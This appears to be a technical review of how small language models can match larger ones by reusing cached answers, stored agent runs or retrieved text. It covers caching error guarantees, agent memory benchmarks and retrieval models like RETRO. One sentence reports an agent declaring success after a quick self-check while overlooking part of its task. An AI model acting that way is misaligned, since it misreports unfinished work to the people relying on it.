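Another option is to keep the threshold loose and have a second model check each near match. For every match with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.97, Xin and Abouelseoud had a very small model read the new question together with the stored answer and score the fit. A perfect checker would have added about 21 points to the hit rate on chat prompts and 28 on web searches at the same error rate. Without further training, the real checker added between 0.9 and 3.1 points on chat and usually lowered the hit rate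 on web searches. After training on examples from the same traffic, it beat the threshold alone in all 18 comparisons, by up to 6.9 points on chat and 2.3 on search.

That training can go out of date. On support messages to the cable company Comcast, the share of near matches with a reusable reply rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% in the later test period, and training made the checker worse. Both shares may be underestimates, because Xin and Abouelseoud counted a reply as reusable only if the company had later sent a nearly identical one. Still, such low shares suggest that in real customer service a similar question often needs a different answer.

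Adding a second model does not always help elsewhere either. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, none of ten such models improved on the best embedding model alone. Several ranked true matches above false ones well, but their scores were so close together that no single threshold separated true matches from false ones well.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, use a more specific check. They list the conditions that must hold for a stored answer to remain safe, such as the user's permissions or the date, and look for each one in the new request. They tested 3,225 pairs where these conditions could change. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, 10.4% of the reused answers were unsafe. Their system cut this to 0.4% and reused slightly more of the safe answers. For Ms. Chen's loan, the equivalent would be to store "50 dollars down" as a condition of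 the answer.

### What a guarantee promises

Some caches let the operator set a limit on errors instead of a threshold. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, introduced the best-known design. Let c be the probability that the stored answer agrees with what the large model would say now, and let e be the probability that the system calls the large model anyway. The user then gets the large model's answer with probability

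e + (1 − e)·c

To keep this at or above 1 − δ, where δ is the operator's limit, the system needs

e ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − c)

With a limit of 1%, the system must call the large model on at least 80% of requests where the stored answer has a 95% chance of agreeing. If the chance is 98%, it must call the large model on half of them, and at 99% or higher it doesn't need to call it at all.

The system estimates c separately for each stored entry. Whenever it calls the large model, it compares the new answer with the stored one and records whether they agree and how similar the questions were. It then fits an S-shaped curve to these records and uses a pessimistic estimate from it. The proof assumes that a curve of this shape describes the data correctly and that requests are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't change.

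The guarantee covers agreement with the large model, not the gold labels, so it can mean little on hard tasks. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), the model answered only 8% to 38% of questions correctly, and when a rebuilt version of vCache stored those answers, 62% to 92% of its hits were wrong by the gold labels.

The promise also limits how far a cache can beat the large model. If two systems give the same answer to at least 99% of requests, their scores can differ by at most one point. MemBoost leads the large model by 2.4 points, so its answers must differ from the large model's on at least 2.4% of requests, which a 1% limit would not allow.

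Schroeder and colleagues report that vCache gets up to 12.5 times as many hits as fixed thresholds, with up to 26 times fewer errors. Its hit rates have been less impressive in later tests. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that vCache made only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed, because it doesn't reuse an entry until it has made at least four comparisons for it. With a 1% error limit, it answered 16.4% of chat prompts and 3.5% of web searches from its cache.

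The paper's own system, Surplus, pools the comparisons for questions found to share an answer and uses its error allowance on the safest matches. It answered 25.5% and 6.9% of questions and stayed within the error limit in all 15 tests. A fixed threshold of 0.97 answered far more, 65.6% and 23.2%, but in its worst test it made ten times the permitted number of errors.

Xin and Abouelseoud got much lower figures from vCache: 1.2% of chat prompts and 0.8% of web searches at the same 1% limit. A likely reason is that they stored every request, including paraphrases of entries already in memory. The comparisons were then spread over many near-identical entries, so few entries reached the minimum. vCache's published procedure adds a new entry only when the fresh answer disagrees with the stored one.

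A threshold can also fail when the traffic changes. Cui and colleagues set one using the first tenth of a stream in which the topics arrived one after another, then kept it fixed. By the end, the error rate was more than 11 times the limit.

### Stored letters and reordered options

In a multiple-choice exam, a stored letter can become wrong when the same options appear in a different order. The letter J answers Ms. Chen's question only if 14.4% is the tenth option. If someone shuffles the ten options at random, any fixed letter is correct a tenth of the time, so a memory that replays letters would score about 10% however good the large model was. If the embedding covers only the question and not its options, the shuffled version still has a similarity of 1, so the similarity score would not reveal the change.

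If the system stores the text of the answer, such as "14.4%", it can look for that text among the new options even when their order has changed. The lookup fails if the new exam writes the option as "0.144" or "a little over 14%". Options like "both A and C" depend on the order even when stored as text.

The stored text may also depend on which wrong options the question included. GPT-4o picked 15.2% only because it was the option closest to its own result. If a new version of the exam leaves out 15.2%, the stored answer matches no option, even though the same reasoning would lead GPT-4o to pick a different one.

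A small model can handle many of these cases, because recognising "0.144" as 14.4% is much easier than calculating it. But it has to read the options rather than just repeat the stored letter. Tongyi Deep Research at first made this mistake with reordered options on some websites. MemBoost's streams left each question unchanged, so a stored letter always referred to the same option.

### Can a small model repair a near match?

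A worked solution gives the small model steps to reuse for the version with 150 dollars down. If the entry contains only "14.4%", the small model has to redo the whole calculation, so it can hardly be more accurate on such questions than it is alone.

TweakLLM is the clearest attempt to repair the stored reply so that it fits the new question. Its prompt tells the small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that a much larger model (here GPT-4o) wrote the reply, and lets it depart from that reply if the questions differ a lot.

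Cheema and colleagues first surveyed university and A-level students about replies to 120 Quora questions, 40 from each of three similarity bands. They kept 175 of the 194 responses. The students were about equally satisfied with the small model's adapted replies and with fresh replies by GPT-4o. For questions with similarity above 0.9, they found 82.6% of the adapted replies satisfactory, compared with 77.4% of GPT-4o's. When they saw two replies side by side, they preferred GPT-4o's 213 times, and preferred the adapted one or called a draw 274 times. The second count combines draws with wins for the small model, so it doesn't show which model won more often.

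In a larger test, three copies of GPT-4o with different instructions debated each pair of replies for two rounds and then voted. The table shows how often they judged the adapted reply at least as good as a fresh one from GPT-4o.

| Similarity | Quora questions | Chatbot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7–0.8 | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 46.1% | 47.9% |

Cheema and colleagues take this as support for the survey, since the adapted replies do better as similarity rises. But the judges preferred GPT-4o's own reply more than half the time in every similarity band. They may have favoured their own model's style, and people viewed the adapted replies more favourably than the judges did. Llama did clearly worse without a stored reply, so having one helped.

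The possible saving is large. In one collection of chatbot conversations, 68% of prompts had a stored question with a similarity score above 0.8, which would cut the cost to about 35% of the original. In another collection, 40% of prompts did, which would cut the cost to about 61%.

The study measures which replies people and models like, but an adapted reply can be pleasant to read and still be wrong. Cheema and colleagues argue that their system can handle pairs such as "Why is X good?" and "Why is X bad?", but they give no separate results for them. Xin and Abouelseoud also tried rewriting answers that their trained checker had rejected, and concluded that rewriting was no substitute for training the checker.

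### Finding an answer in a passage

Pandey tested the more basic skill of taking an answer from text that contains it. Pandey started with 1,000 factual questions, half of them real search queries and half from HotpotQA, and kept the 756 for which a Wikipedia passage contained the gold answer.

Each model first answered every question without help. Pandey then split the questions by whether the model had got them right, and asked them again with the passage in the prompt. The table gives the share answered correctly on the second attempt. An answer counted as correct if it matched the gold label almost word for word.

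| Model size | Wrong without help | Right without help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| 3 billion | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.6% | 58.4% |

The last column is more worrying for a service, because the 7-billion-parameter model lost about four in ten of the answers it had known, even though the passage contained the right answer. It had failed most questions at first, so the gains outweighed the losses and its overall score rose by 4.2 points. With passages from an ordinary search, which often lacked the answer, the score fell by about 3 points.

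When the 7-billion-parameter model was given the right passage and still failed, 61% of its responses had little relation to the text, and in another 24% it declined to answer. In a smaller trial, telling the 3-billion-parameter model that it could ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference. It scored 12.5% when told this, 12.0% when not told, and 19.5% when given no passages.

The study's design exaggerates some of these losses. The questions a model got "right without help" include lucky guesses, and it would lose some of those on any second attempt with a different prompt. The strict marking also rejects correct answers inside a longer sentence, and giving the model a passage may lead it to write longer sentences. Neither problem explains all of the losses, since Llama 3.1 8B, running without compression, also dropped from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5% overall when it received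 search results.

Other limits make the result harder to apply to stored answers. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia, and some of them contained the answer only by coincidence. Pandey tested only questions whose answer is a short piece of text and left out tasks where the model has to reason from what it reads.

### Copying and reasoning

An older line of work did test reasoning with retrieved text. A nearest-neighbour language model keeps a large store of text fragments, each with the token that came next. At every step it finds the stored fragments most similar to the text so far and mixes their next tokens into its own prediction:

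p(next token) = λ · p(from memory) + (1 − λ) · p(from model)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the memory. The method amounts to copying one token at a time. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that such models did well on tasks that only require recognising a pattern in the input, such as telling whether a review is positive. They struggled when the answer required combining several facts, and even perfect retrieval didn't fix this. For example, if a sentence should end with the capital of the country where a composer was born, the most similar stored fragments may all end with the names of capitals, but similar wording doesn't supply the composer's country of birth, which determines the right one.

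Those models are now obsolete, and current systems put the retrieved text in the prompt, where the model can reason about it. Pandey's results are mixed on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The 7-billion-parameter model recovered 16.9% of the HotpotQA answers it hadn't known, compared with 12.5% for the search queries. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the passage already contained the final answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 70% of the HotpotQA answers it had known, compared with 53% for the search queries.

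Storing the reasoning can work better than storing only the answers. In *Many Steps into One*, a memory of plain answers was only as accurate as the model that wrote them, at 8% to 38%. A memory of verified derivations reached 25% to 65%. The system reran the stored steps for each new question, so the model didn't have to reproduce them.

No single experiment compares how well a small model copies a stored answer with how well it uses one to answer a new question, but the gap looks large. Ministral-3-3B matched the large model when MemBoost's memory mostly held an answer to the same question. Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model usually failed to find an answer it hadn't already known, even in a suitable passage. The two results don't measure the gap, because the models, questions and scoring differ, and multiple choice is more forgiving. They do show that success with exact repeats doesn't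 predict how well a small model will find an answer in a text, let alone work out a new rate for Ms. Chen's loan.

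## Does the advantage survive on tasks the memory has not seen?

A stored exam answer is of little use for a new question, so the best evidence on new tasks comes from agents, systems in which a model operates software or moves around a simulated home one command at a time. The model has no list of options to guess from, and a program checks whether the apps or the home ended up in the right state. The memory holds the large model's worked solutions, including the commands it issued and the responses it got. Some of those commands may be useful in a different task.

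### Two small models ahead of GPT-5-mini

Kim and colleagues tested four small models on the same tasks that GPT-5-mini had run to fill the memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. BFCL V3 consists of 200 scripted conversations in which the model must call the right software functions at every turn.

| Model | AppWorld, alone | AppWorld, with memory | BFCL V3, alone | BFCL V3, with memory |
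|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | not tested | 36.5 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 24.4 | 54.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.6 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9 | 27.4 | 9.0 | 14.5 |

On AppWorld's 168 tasks, Gemma solves seven more than GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-8B solves three more. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 5.5 points, which is larger than either lead. Kim and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B five times and found a standard deviation of less than one point, but all five runs used the same tasks, so that figure doesn't show how the models would compare on other tasks.

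The leads on BFCL V3 are larger but are weaker evidence, because Gemma and Qwen3-8B were already ahead of GPT-5-mini without a memory. Gemma also reached 44.5% with a memory made from its own runs, and using GPT-5-mini's runs instead helped it solve only three more tasks out of 200. AppWorld is better evidence that the large model contributed something, because Gemma reached only 25.6% there with a memory made from its own runs.

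No small model beat GPT-5-mini on a third test, ToolSandbox, which has 129 conversations with a simulated user. The best small model scored 25.6%, and GPT-5-mini scored 28.7%. GPT-5-mini is also far from the strongest model available. Kim and colleagues measured GPT-5.5 at 91.1% on AppWorld, and none of their small models scored close to that.

### Removing the task's own solution

Kim and colleagues repeated the test only for Qwen3-4B, letting it retrieve entries from every task except the one it was working on.

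| Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | BFCL V3 | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 14.9 | 15.5 | 16.3 |
| Full memory | 49.4 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| Memory without the task's own solution | 46.4 | 31.0 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, for comparison | 50.0 | 36.5 | 28.7 |

Most of the gain remains on tasks that aren't in the memory, so the memory does more than replay solutions. But Qwen3-4B loses its only lead over GPT-5-mini, on BFCL V3, where about a third of the improvement depended on having the solution to the same task. The rise on ToolSandbox amounts to four tasks, and the paper doesn't explain it.

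Gemma and Qwen3-8B are the two models that beat GPT-5-mini on AppWorld, but nobody has retested them this way. If each lost the same three points as Qwen3-4B, Gemma would score about 51%, still above GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-8B would score about 49%, below it.

Even the restricted test is easier than it sounds, because excluding a task's own solution leaves the solutions to two similar tasks in the memory. AppWorld's tasks come in groups of three with similar instructions for different simulated users, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025). *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) gives the example of following all the classical artists on Spotify who have at least 22 followers. The related tasks change the genre, the minimum number of followers and the data in the app.

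GPT-5-mini solved half the tasks. The memory would contain a related task that it had solved for about three quarters of the tasks if its successes were spread at random, and for half of the tasks if it always solved either all or none of the tasks in a related group.

In a stricter test, Kim and colleagues built the memory from about 70% of the tasks and tested on the rest. With the memory, Qwen3-4B's score on AppWorld rose from 16.1% to 41.1%, which would fit a rise from 9 to 23 tasks solved out of 56. AppWorld's related tasks come in groups of three, and 56 is not a multiple of three, so at least one group must have had tasks on both sides of the split. *ExpHarness* (2026) reports that AppWorld's test set has 56 groups, so the split may have held back one task from each. Kim and colleagues don't say how they divided the tasks.

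Its main worked example doesn't show transfer between tasks either. The task is to approve this month's payment requests on Venmo, a payment app, and then move the remaining balance to a card ending in 8907. The stored code that helps Qwen3-4B finish also looks for a card ending in 8907, so it almost certainly comes from GPT-5-mini's solution to the same task.

### New errands and harder errands

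Sarukkai and colleagues kept the stored tasks separate from the test tasks from the start. On ALFWorld, their system completed 96% of the 134 chores and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 89%, a lead of nine or ten chores. An appendix gives the system's score as 94%, which would reduce the lead to seven. The standard error of the difference is a little over three points, so the lead is about two standard errors with the higher score and one and a half with the lower. When the small model, GPT-4.1-mini, used the memory without any calls to Sonnet, it completed two or three fewer chores than Sonnet.

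In the full system, Sonnet chose 3.9% of the actions, which added about nine points to the 87% that GPT-4.1-mini scored with the memory alone. Without the memory, the same escalation rule raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 18% to 63%, with Sonnet choosing 10% of the actions. It isn't clear whether Sonnet could read the stored runs when the system called it. The published procedure doesn't pass them to Sonnet, but the appendix says Sonnet had their help.

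The system did not beat Sonnet on AppWorld, where Sarukkai and colleagues filled the memory from 147 tasks and tested on 168 others.

| AppWorld difficulty | Tasks | Small model alone | Full system | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 57 | 51% | 91% | 96% |
| 2 | 48 | 29% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 (hardest) | 63 | 6% | 43% | 71% |
| All | 168 | 28% | 66% | 83% |

The full system completed about three fewer tasks than Sonnet at the easiest level and about eighteen fewer at the hardest. Sonnet supplied 22% of the system's actions, a larger share than in the simulated home. With the memory but no calls to Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini reached 55%, still nearly double its score alone. The full system cost 29% as much as running Sonnet.

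Sarukkai and colleagues then took 53 tasks that Sonnet solved and GPT-4.1-mini failed even with the memory. They asked another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to find the step where the two diverged and check whether the stored runs could explain it. Gemini found an explanation in 48 cases, and in 33 of those it was that the retrieved runs didn't show a necessary operation. One task, for example, was to remove songs from a Spotify queue. Sonnet deleted them from back to front so that the remaining songs' positions didn't shift. GPT-4.1-mini had three stored runs to read, including one that listed a queue, but none that deleted anything from one. Sarukkai and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's diagnoses may be wrong.

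### How new is an "unseen" chore?

The 134 ALFWorld test chores take place in rooms that don't appear in the training set, but they are of the same six kinds as the training chores (*EnactOpt*, 2026). For example, a model may have to heat a potato in an unfamiliar kitchen after reading about heating a cup in another one.

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, argue that the ALFWorld test is too close to the training set to show much about new tasks. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model (trained it further, changing its parameters) on successful runs by a scripted expert. The model then completed 94.1% of the test chores, compared with the expert's 89.6%. Sarukkai and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on Sonnet's runs. It reached 94% without a memory or any calls to Sonnet. On ALFWorld, then, a model can outperform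 the one whose runs it was trained on just by becoming familiar with six kinds of chore.

In a harder test, Ferraz and colleagues split the chore types into easy and hard groups. They gave Ministral 3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, up to four stored runs by the scripted expert, and varied which group the runs came from.

| Memory | Easy chores completed | Hard chores completed |
|---|---|---|
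| None | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| Runs of easy chores | 63.0% | 7.1% |
| Runs of hard chores | 40.2% | 62.8% |

With only easy chores in its memory, the model almost always failed the hard ones. Stored runs of hard chores helped with easy chores more than the reverse, probably because hard chores often contain the steps of easy ones. As in the Spotify example, a stored run helps with a new task if it contains the operations the task needs.

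The small model also has to be able to use what it reads. In a related experiment, Gemma 3-4B completed 4.9% of the hard chores even with stored runs of the right kind. Ferraz and colleagues then fine-tuned it on easy chores with stored runs in the prompt, and its score on the hard chores rose to 73.8%. When they fine-tuned it on the same easy chores without stored runs and added the runs only at the test, it scored 3.3%.

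### Separating memory from training

*DuoMem* (Hosseini, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) also combined a memory with fine-tuning. Its large model was Qwen2.5-72B, and its main small model was Qwen3-4B, from a newer generation. For each ALFWorld chore, the memory supplies ten short summaries of earlier runs and one complete demonstration. Each model wrote its own summaries for the results in the table's middle column, and the large model wrote them for the last column.

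| Model | No memory | Memory with its own summaries | Memory with the large model's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 55.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the large model's runs | 42.1% | 72.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.1% | 91.4% | same as its own |

The abstract reports the rise from 4.3% to 77.9%, but the table shows that little of it depends on the large model's writing. Scores were 1.4 points higher with the large model's summaries than with the small model's own before fine-tuning, and 5.8 points higher after it. Judging by the paper's formulas, both models summarised the same runs, so these differences measure the quality of the summaries, not of the runs.

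Fine-tuning added 37.8 points when the small model had no memory and 21.5 points when it had a memory of the large model's summaries. That memory added 52.1 points before fine-tuning and 35.8 after it. Each added less when the other was already in place, so they probably give the small model some of the same knowledge.

Hosseini and colleagues describe the memory and fine-tuning as complementary, because the memory improves the small model's input while fine-tuning improves how it acts. That fits the Qwen3-4B results, but Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the large model. It scored 64.3% with its own summaries and no fine-tuning, and the same with the large model's summaries and fine-tuning.

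Letting the small model reason for longer worked at least as well as the full method. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before each action scored 82.9% with the demonstration alone, compared with 77.9% for the full method, without fine-tuning on the large model's runs or using its summaries. But in the same study, switching on reasoning made Qwen3-8B four to seven times slower.

The size of the test set is uncertain because the paper reports 134 chores, but its percentages fit 140. For example, 4.3% is six chores out of 140, but no whole number of chores out of 134 gives that figure. ALFWorld has a set of 140 chores whose rooms overlap with those in training, so the test chores may have been less new than the paper reports.

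In one published example, the task is certainly familiar to the memory, which supplies a summary written for the same instruction in another room. The task is to clean a spatula and put it in a drawer. Without a memory, Qwen3-4B tried to open drawers from across the room, which ALFWorld doesn't allow. With the memory, it walked to each place first, but then picked up a butterknife on the grounds that it "can serve as a spatula for many tasks". After fine-tuning, it found the spatula and finished in 14 steps.

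### Why reading the runs can beat writing them

Kim and colleagues argue that their small models beat GPT-5-mini because the memory gives them general patterns of decision-making, which each model applies in its own way. But their comparison of formats suggests that the gain from the subtask entries depends on the code in them. When they replaced that code with plain-language descriptions, Qwen3-4B's AppWorld score fell from 49.4% to 23.2%, close to the 24.1% it scored with no subtask entries. If general patterns were responsible for the gain, the descriptions should have preserved much of it.

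The stored code can help a small model avoid mistakes that the large model made. In one entry, GPT-5-mini requested 50 liked songs per page from Spotify, got an error, and tried again with 20, the maximum. A small model that reads this entry can request 20 straight away, while GPT-5-mini starts its next task without the record and may make the same mistake again. With the memory, Gemma needed an average of 7.2 turns per AppWorld task, compared with GPT-5-mini's 10.1.

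This would also explain how a small model can complete tasks that the large model failed. The memory contains only successful runs, so Gemma, which finished seven tasks ahead, must have completed at least about seven that had no stored solution. It could still have learned from other entries how to log in, page through a list or read a date. Sarukkai and colleagues explain their lead on ALFWorld in a similar way. A few examples seem to be enough to learn some of these skills. On AppWorld, GPT-4.1-mini did substantially better with five stored runs than with none, and five runs can't cover the content of 168 tasks.

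If this explanation is right, GPT-5-mini should also improve when it can read its own stored runs. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, but *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, gave GPT-5-mini its own notes from other sets of programming tasks. The share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, averaged over six benchmarks.

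That gain is much smaller than the ones on AppWorld, and the best format was different. General lessons gave the 56.0%, while raw command records gave 53.4%. The two studies can both be right because every AppWorld task uses the same apps, so working code for one task will often run in another. Programming benchmarks differ in their languages, files and tools. In one failed task, the model copied commands from a stored run and hit an error because they didn't suit the new program.

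The researchers also had GPT-5 sort the cases where notes turned a failure into a success. Most of the help came from working habits, such as reading the relevant files before editing and testing a change before submitting it, while 5.5% came from specific algorithms. Some habits did harm. The model would sometimes run a quick check of its own, then declare success and overlook part of the task.

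Written advice doesn't always help. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested skills, which are instruction files that a language model writes for a type of task. It found no reliable gain for cheap models, standard large ones or models that reason at length. A file of core instructions and examples raised Gemini Flash's score by 7.1 points compared with no file, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 5.4.

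### A stronger source is not always a better one

Kim and colleagues also filled the AppWorld memory with runs from other models. In every case, they tested the small models on the same tasks those runs came from.

| Model that filled the memory | Its own score | Qwen3-4B with the memory | Qwen3-8B with the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.6% | 38.1% | 57.1% |
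| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 29.8% | 39.3% |

Qwen3-8B beat the two weaker sources and scored far below the two stronger ones. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.5 as the source raised the source's score by 41 points and Qwen3-8B's by seven. GPT-5.5 solved 153 of the 168 test tasks, so the memory contained a successful run of nearly every one, but Qwen3-8B must still have failed at least a third of those 153.

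Qwen3-4B did best with GPT-5-mini's runs, though it did almost as well with GPT-5.5's. Kim and colleagues attribute this to compatibility between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini, but that mostly restates the result. They also compared entry formats and retrieval settings using this pair on the same tasks, so the final design may suit the pair unusually well.

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation, based on fine-tuning instead of memory. They trained small models on four large models' successful runs of the same command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four on a standard test of such tasks (69.4%), but training on its runs produced the weakest small models. Training on DeepSeek-V3.2's runs produced the best ones, though DeepSeek itself scored 39.3%. A 32-billion-parameter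 model reached 20.6% after training on DeepSeek's runs and 15.5% after training on Claude's.

DeepSeek more often looked at a file or folder before changing it, which showed the student what each action depended on. Claude took fewer turns and skipped many of these checks. When Yang and colleagues removed the checks from what the student learned to imitate, the 32-billion-parameter student trained on DeepSeek's runs fell to 13.8%. Among DeepSeek's successful runs of the same hard tasks, the shortest produced slightly better students than the longest, so longer runs were not better in themselves. A small model might also find it hard to follow a stored run that skips these checks, but no one has tested this with a memory.

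Weak models may also leave more useful advice because they make more basic mistakes. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), models wrote rules to correct their own errors. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on five of six measures with rules written by the weaker Claude Sonnet than with its own. Opus made few basic errors, so it wrote few rules about them.

Notes from a large model can even lower a small model's score. *MemCollab* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 maths problems, where it scored 52.2% without a memory. Notes taken only from a 32-billion-parameter model's runs lowered that to 50.6%. Notes that compared the two models' runs on the same problems raised it to 67.0%. The comparison may have helped by showing where the small model's approach went wrong.

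### When the large model can read the memory too

Each win so far came from comparing a small model that has a memory with a large model that doesn't. In the two studies that also gave the large model a memory, the small model did worse relative to it. With a memory, Sonnet matched the system of Sarukkai and colleagues or came within two points of it. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, the large model's advantage over the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B grew from 9.2 points to 13.5.

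Hosseini and colleagues also tested a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons before it acts. With the memory but no fine-tuning, it scored 86.4%, less than a point below the 72-billion-parameter model without a memory. When the larger model had a memory of its own, it led by five points. Kim and colleagues did not test GPT-5-mini with the memory entries Gemma read, so their results can't show whether Gemma would stay ahead if both models had them.

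A cheaper model can still come close to an expensive one when both get the same kind of help. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) gave every model a skill file relevant to the task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 92.7, and cost $3.26 per task. GLM 5.1, an open model but not a small one, scored 91.1 and cost $0.89 per task.

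## When can stored knowledge replace model size?

Private facts are the strongest case for the claim that memory can be more useful than model size. For example, if a user mentioned last month whether a friend is single, a small model that can look up the conversation can answer a question about it. A large model without the conversation can only guess, however many parameters it has.

Liu and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo, a benchmark that asks about things people said in long conversations. They used 152 questions about one conversation, which has 214 turns over 19 sessions. Both models are from the Qwen3 series. The small one has 8 billion parameters and the large one has 235 billion. The memory stored the conversation as dated pairs, each made up of a remark and its reply, and a search gave the small model the pairs closest to each question.

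The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in a reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is "What is Caroline's marital status?" and the reference answer is "single". The answer "Single" gets an F1 of 100. "Caroline is single" gets 50, because only one of its three words matches, and a correct twenty-word sentence gets less than 10. An F1 of 30 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were right.

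| Type of question | Questions | 8B alone | 8B with memory | 235B alone | 235B with the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 70 | 17.5 | 46.4 | 19.8 | 61.9 |
| Several facts | 40 | 8.8 | 20.8 | 7.6 | 47.0 |
| General knowledge needed too | 12 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 16.1 | 19.1 |
| Time | 30 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 16.1 |
| All | 152 | 15.4 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 43.9 |

With the memory, the small model scored more than twice as high as the large model without it. The large model scored slightly lower than the small one when neither had the conversation, but Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the large model's longer, more cautious answers, which lower its F1 score.

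The last column shows that the large model could use the facts once it had them. But the large model read about 15,000 tokens per question, while the small model read about 105, including the question itself. Liu and colleagues never gave the large model the same retrieved pairs as the small one, so we can't tell how much of the 13-point gap comes from size and how much from seeing more of the conversation.

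### Questions about time, and other weak spots

Memory lowered the score on questions about time from 14.1 to 10.3. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the format of the entries. If a speaker says on 8 May that something happened "yesterday", the entry includes that date, but the model still has to subtract a day. The large model also did badly on these questions, even when given the whole conversation. Higher scores are possible, since Mem0, a memory system that organises facts into a graph, has a published score of 48.9 on time questions with GPT-4o.

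The drop may also be chance. In another run without memory, the same 8B model answered all 12 general-knowledge questions and scored 9.6, compared with 24.7 in the table. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the score on 12 questions can change by 15 points between runs, a 3.8-point drop on 30 questions is weak evidence of a real effect.

The claimed 96% saving in compute also needs correcting. The formula multiplies tokens by all 235 billion of the large model's parameters, but the model uses only 22 billion of them for each token. If we count only those 22 billion, the small model with memory uses about 47% less compute than the large model alone.

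Liu and colleagues present the memory as a way to reuse a large model's expensive answers, but their tests stored what the two people in the conversation had actually said. When they let a language model write the stored replies in preliminary trials, the memory made results worse because the replies contained made-up details. The replay ceiling helps explain this. A 235-billion-parameter model that has never seen the conversation scores 13.7 on these questions, so replaying its answers would score about the same.

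### Searching a trillion tokens

Researchers were storing facts outside a model's parameters before anyone built such assistants. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, RETRO searches a database of 1.75 trillion tokens for similar passages, then uses them and the text that followed them to help predict the next chunk.

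The largest RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted the next token better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. Retrieval did not help it on the mathematics part or on a set of technical chat logs.

A database that size may contain the test text itself. To check for this, Borgeaud and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that each test chunk shared with its closest passages in the database. RETRO still beat an ordinary model on chunks that shared fewer than eight tokens in a row, and on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the database was complete.

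Leakage clearly mattered on Wikitext103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles. It measures perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would make prediction equally hard, so lower is better. An ordinary model scored 22.96. RETRO scored 18.97 with a Wikipedia database from which Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the test articles. It scored 3.92 with the full database, which still contained text from other sources that overlapped with those articles.

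Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, dispute the conclusion from the low-overlap chunks. Even when a chunk shares only seven tokens with a passage, the whole improvement can come from those seven. They rebuilt a small RETRO and sorted tokens by whether they, and the tokens just before them, appeared in the retrieved text. Almost all the improvement came from tokens that matched, and retrieval made prediction slightly worse on balance for tokens that didn't. Their database was about 2.5% of the original's size, so the full RETRO might do more than copy retrieved text.

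Copying is sometimes what a memory of facts should do. If the next word is someone's birthplace and a retrieved page names it, the model is right to supply that word, even though it counts as overlap. Norlund and colleagues weaken the claim that RETRO combines what it reads with what it has learned, but they don't show that it is useless for looking things up.

### Atlas against GPT-3

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested a model on exam questions rather than text prediction. Their model, Atlas, has 11 billion parameters and reads 20 passages from Wikipedia and the web for each question. It scored 47.9% on the MMLU exam questions after training on five examples per subject. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, had scored 43.9% with five examples in its prompt.

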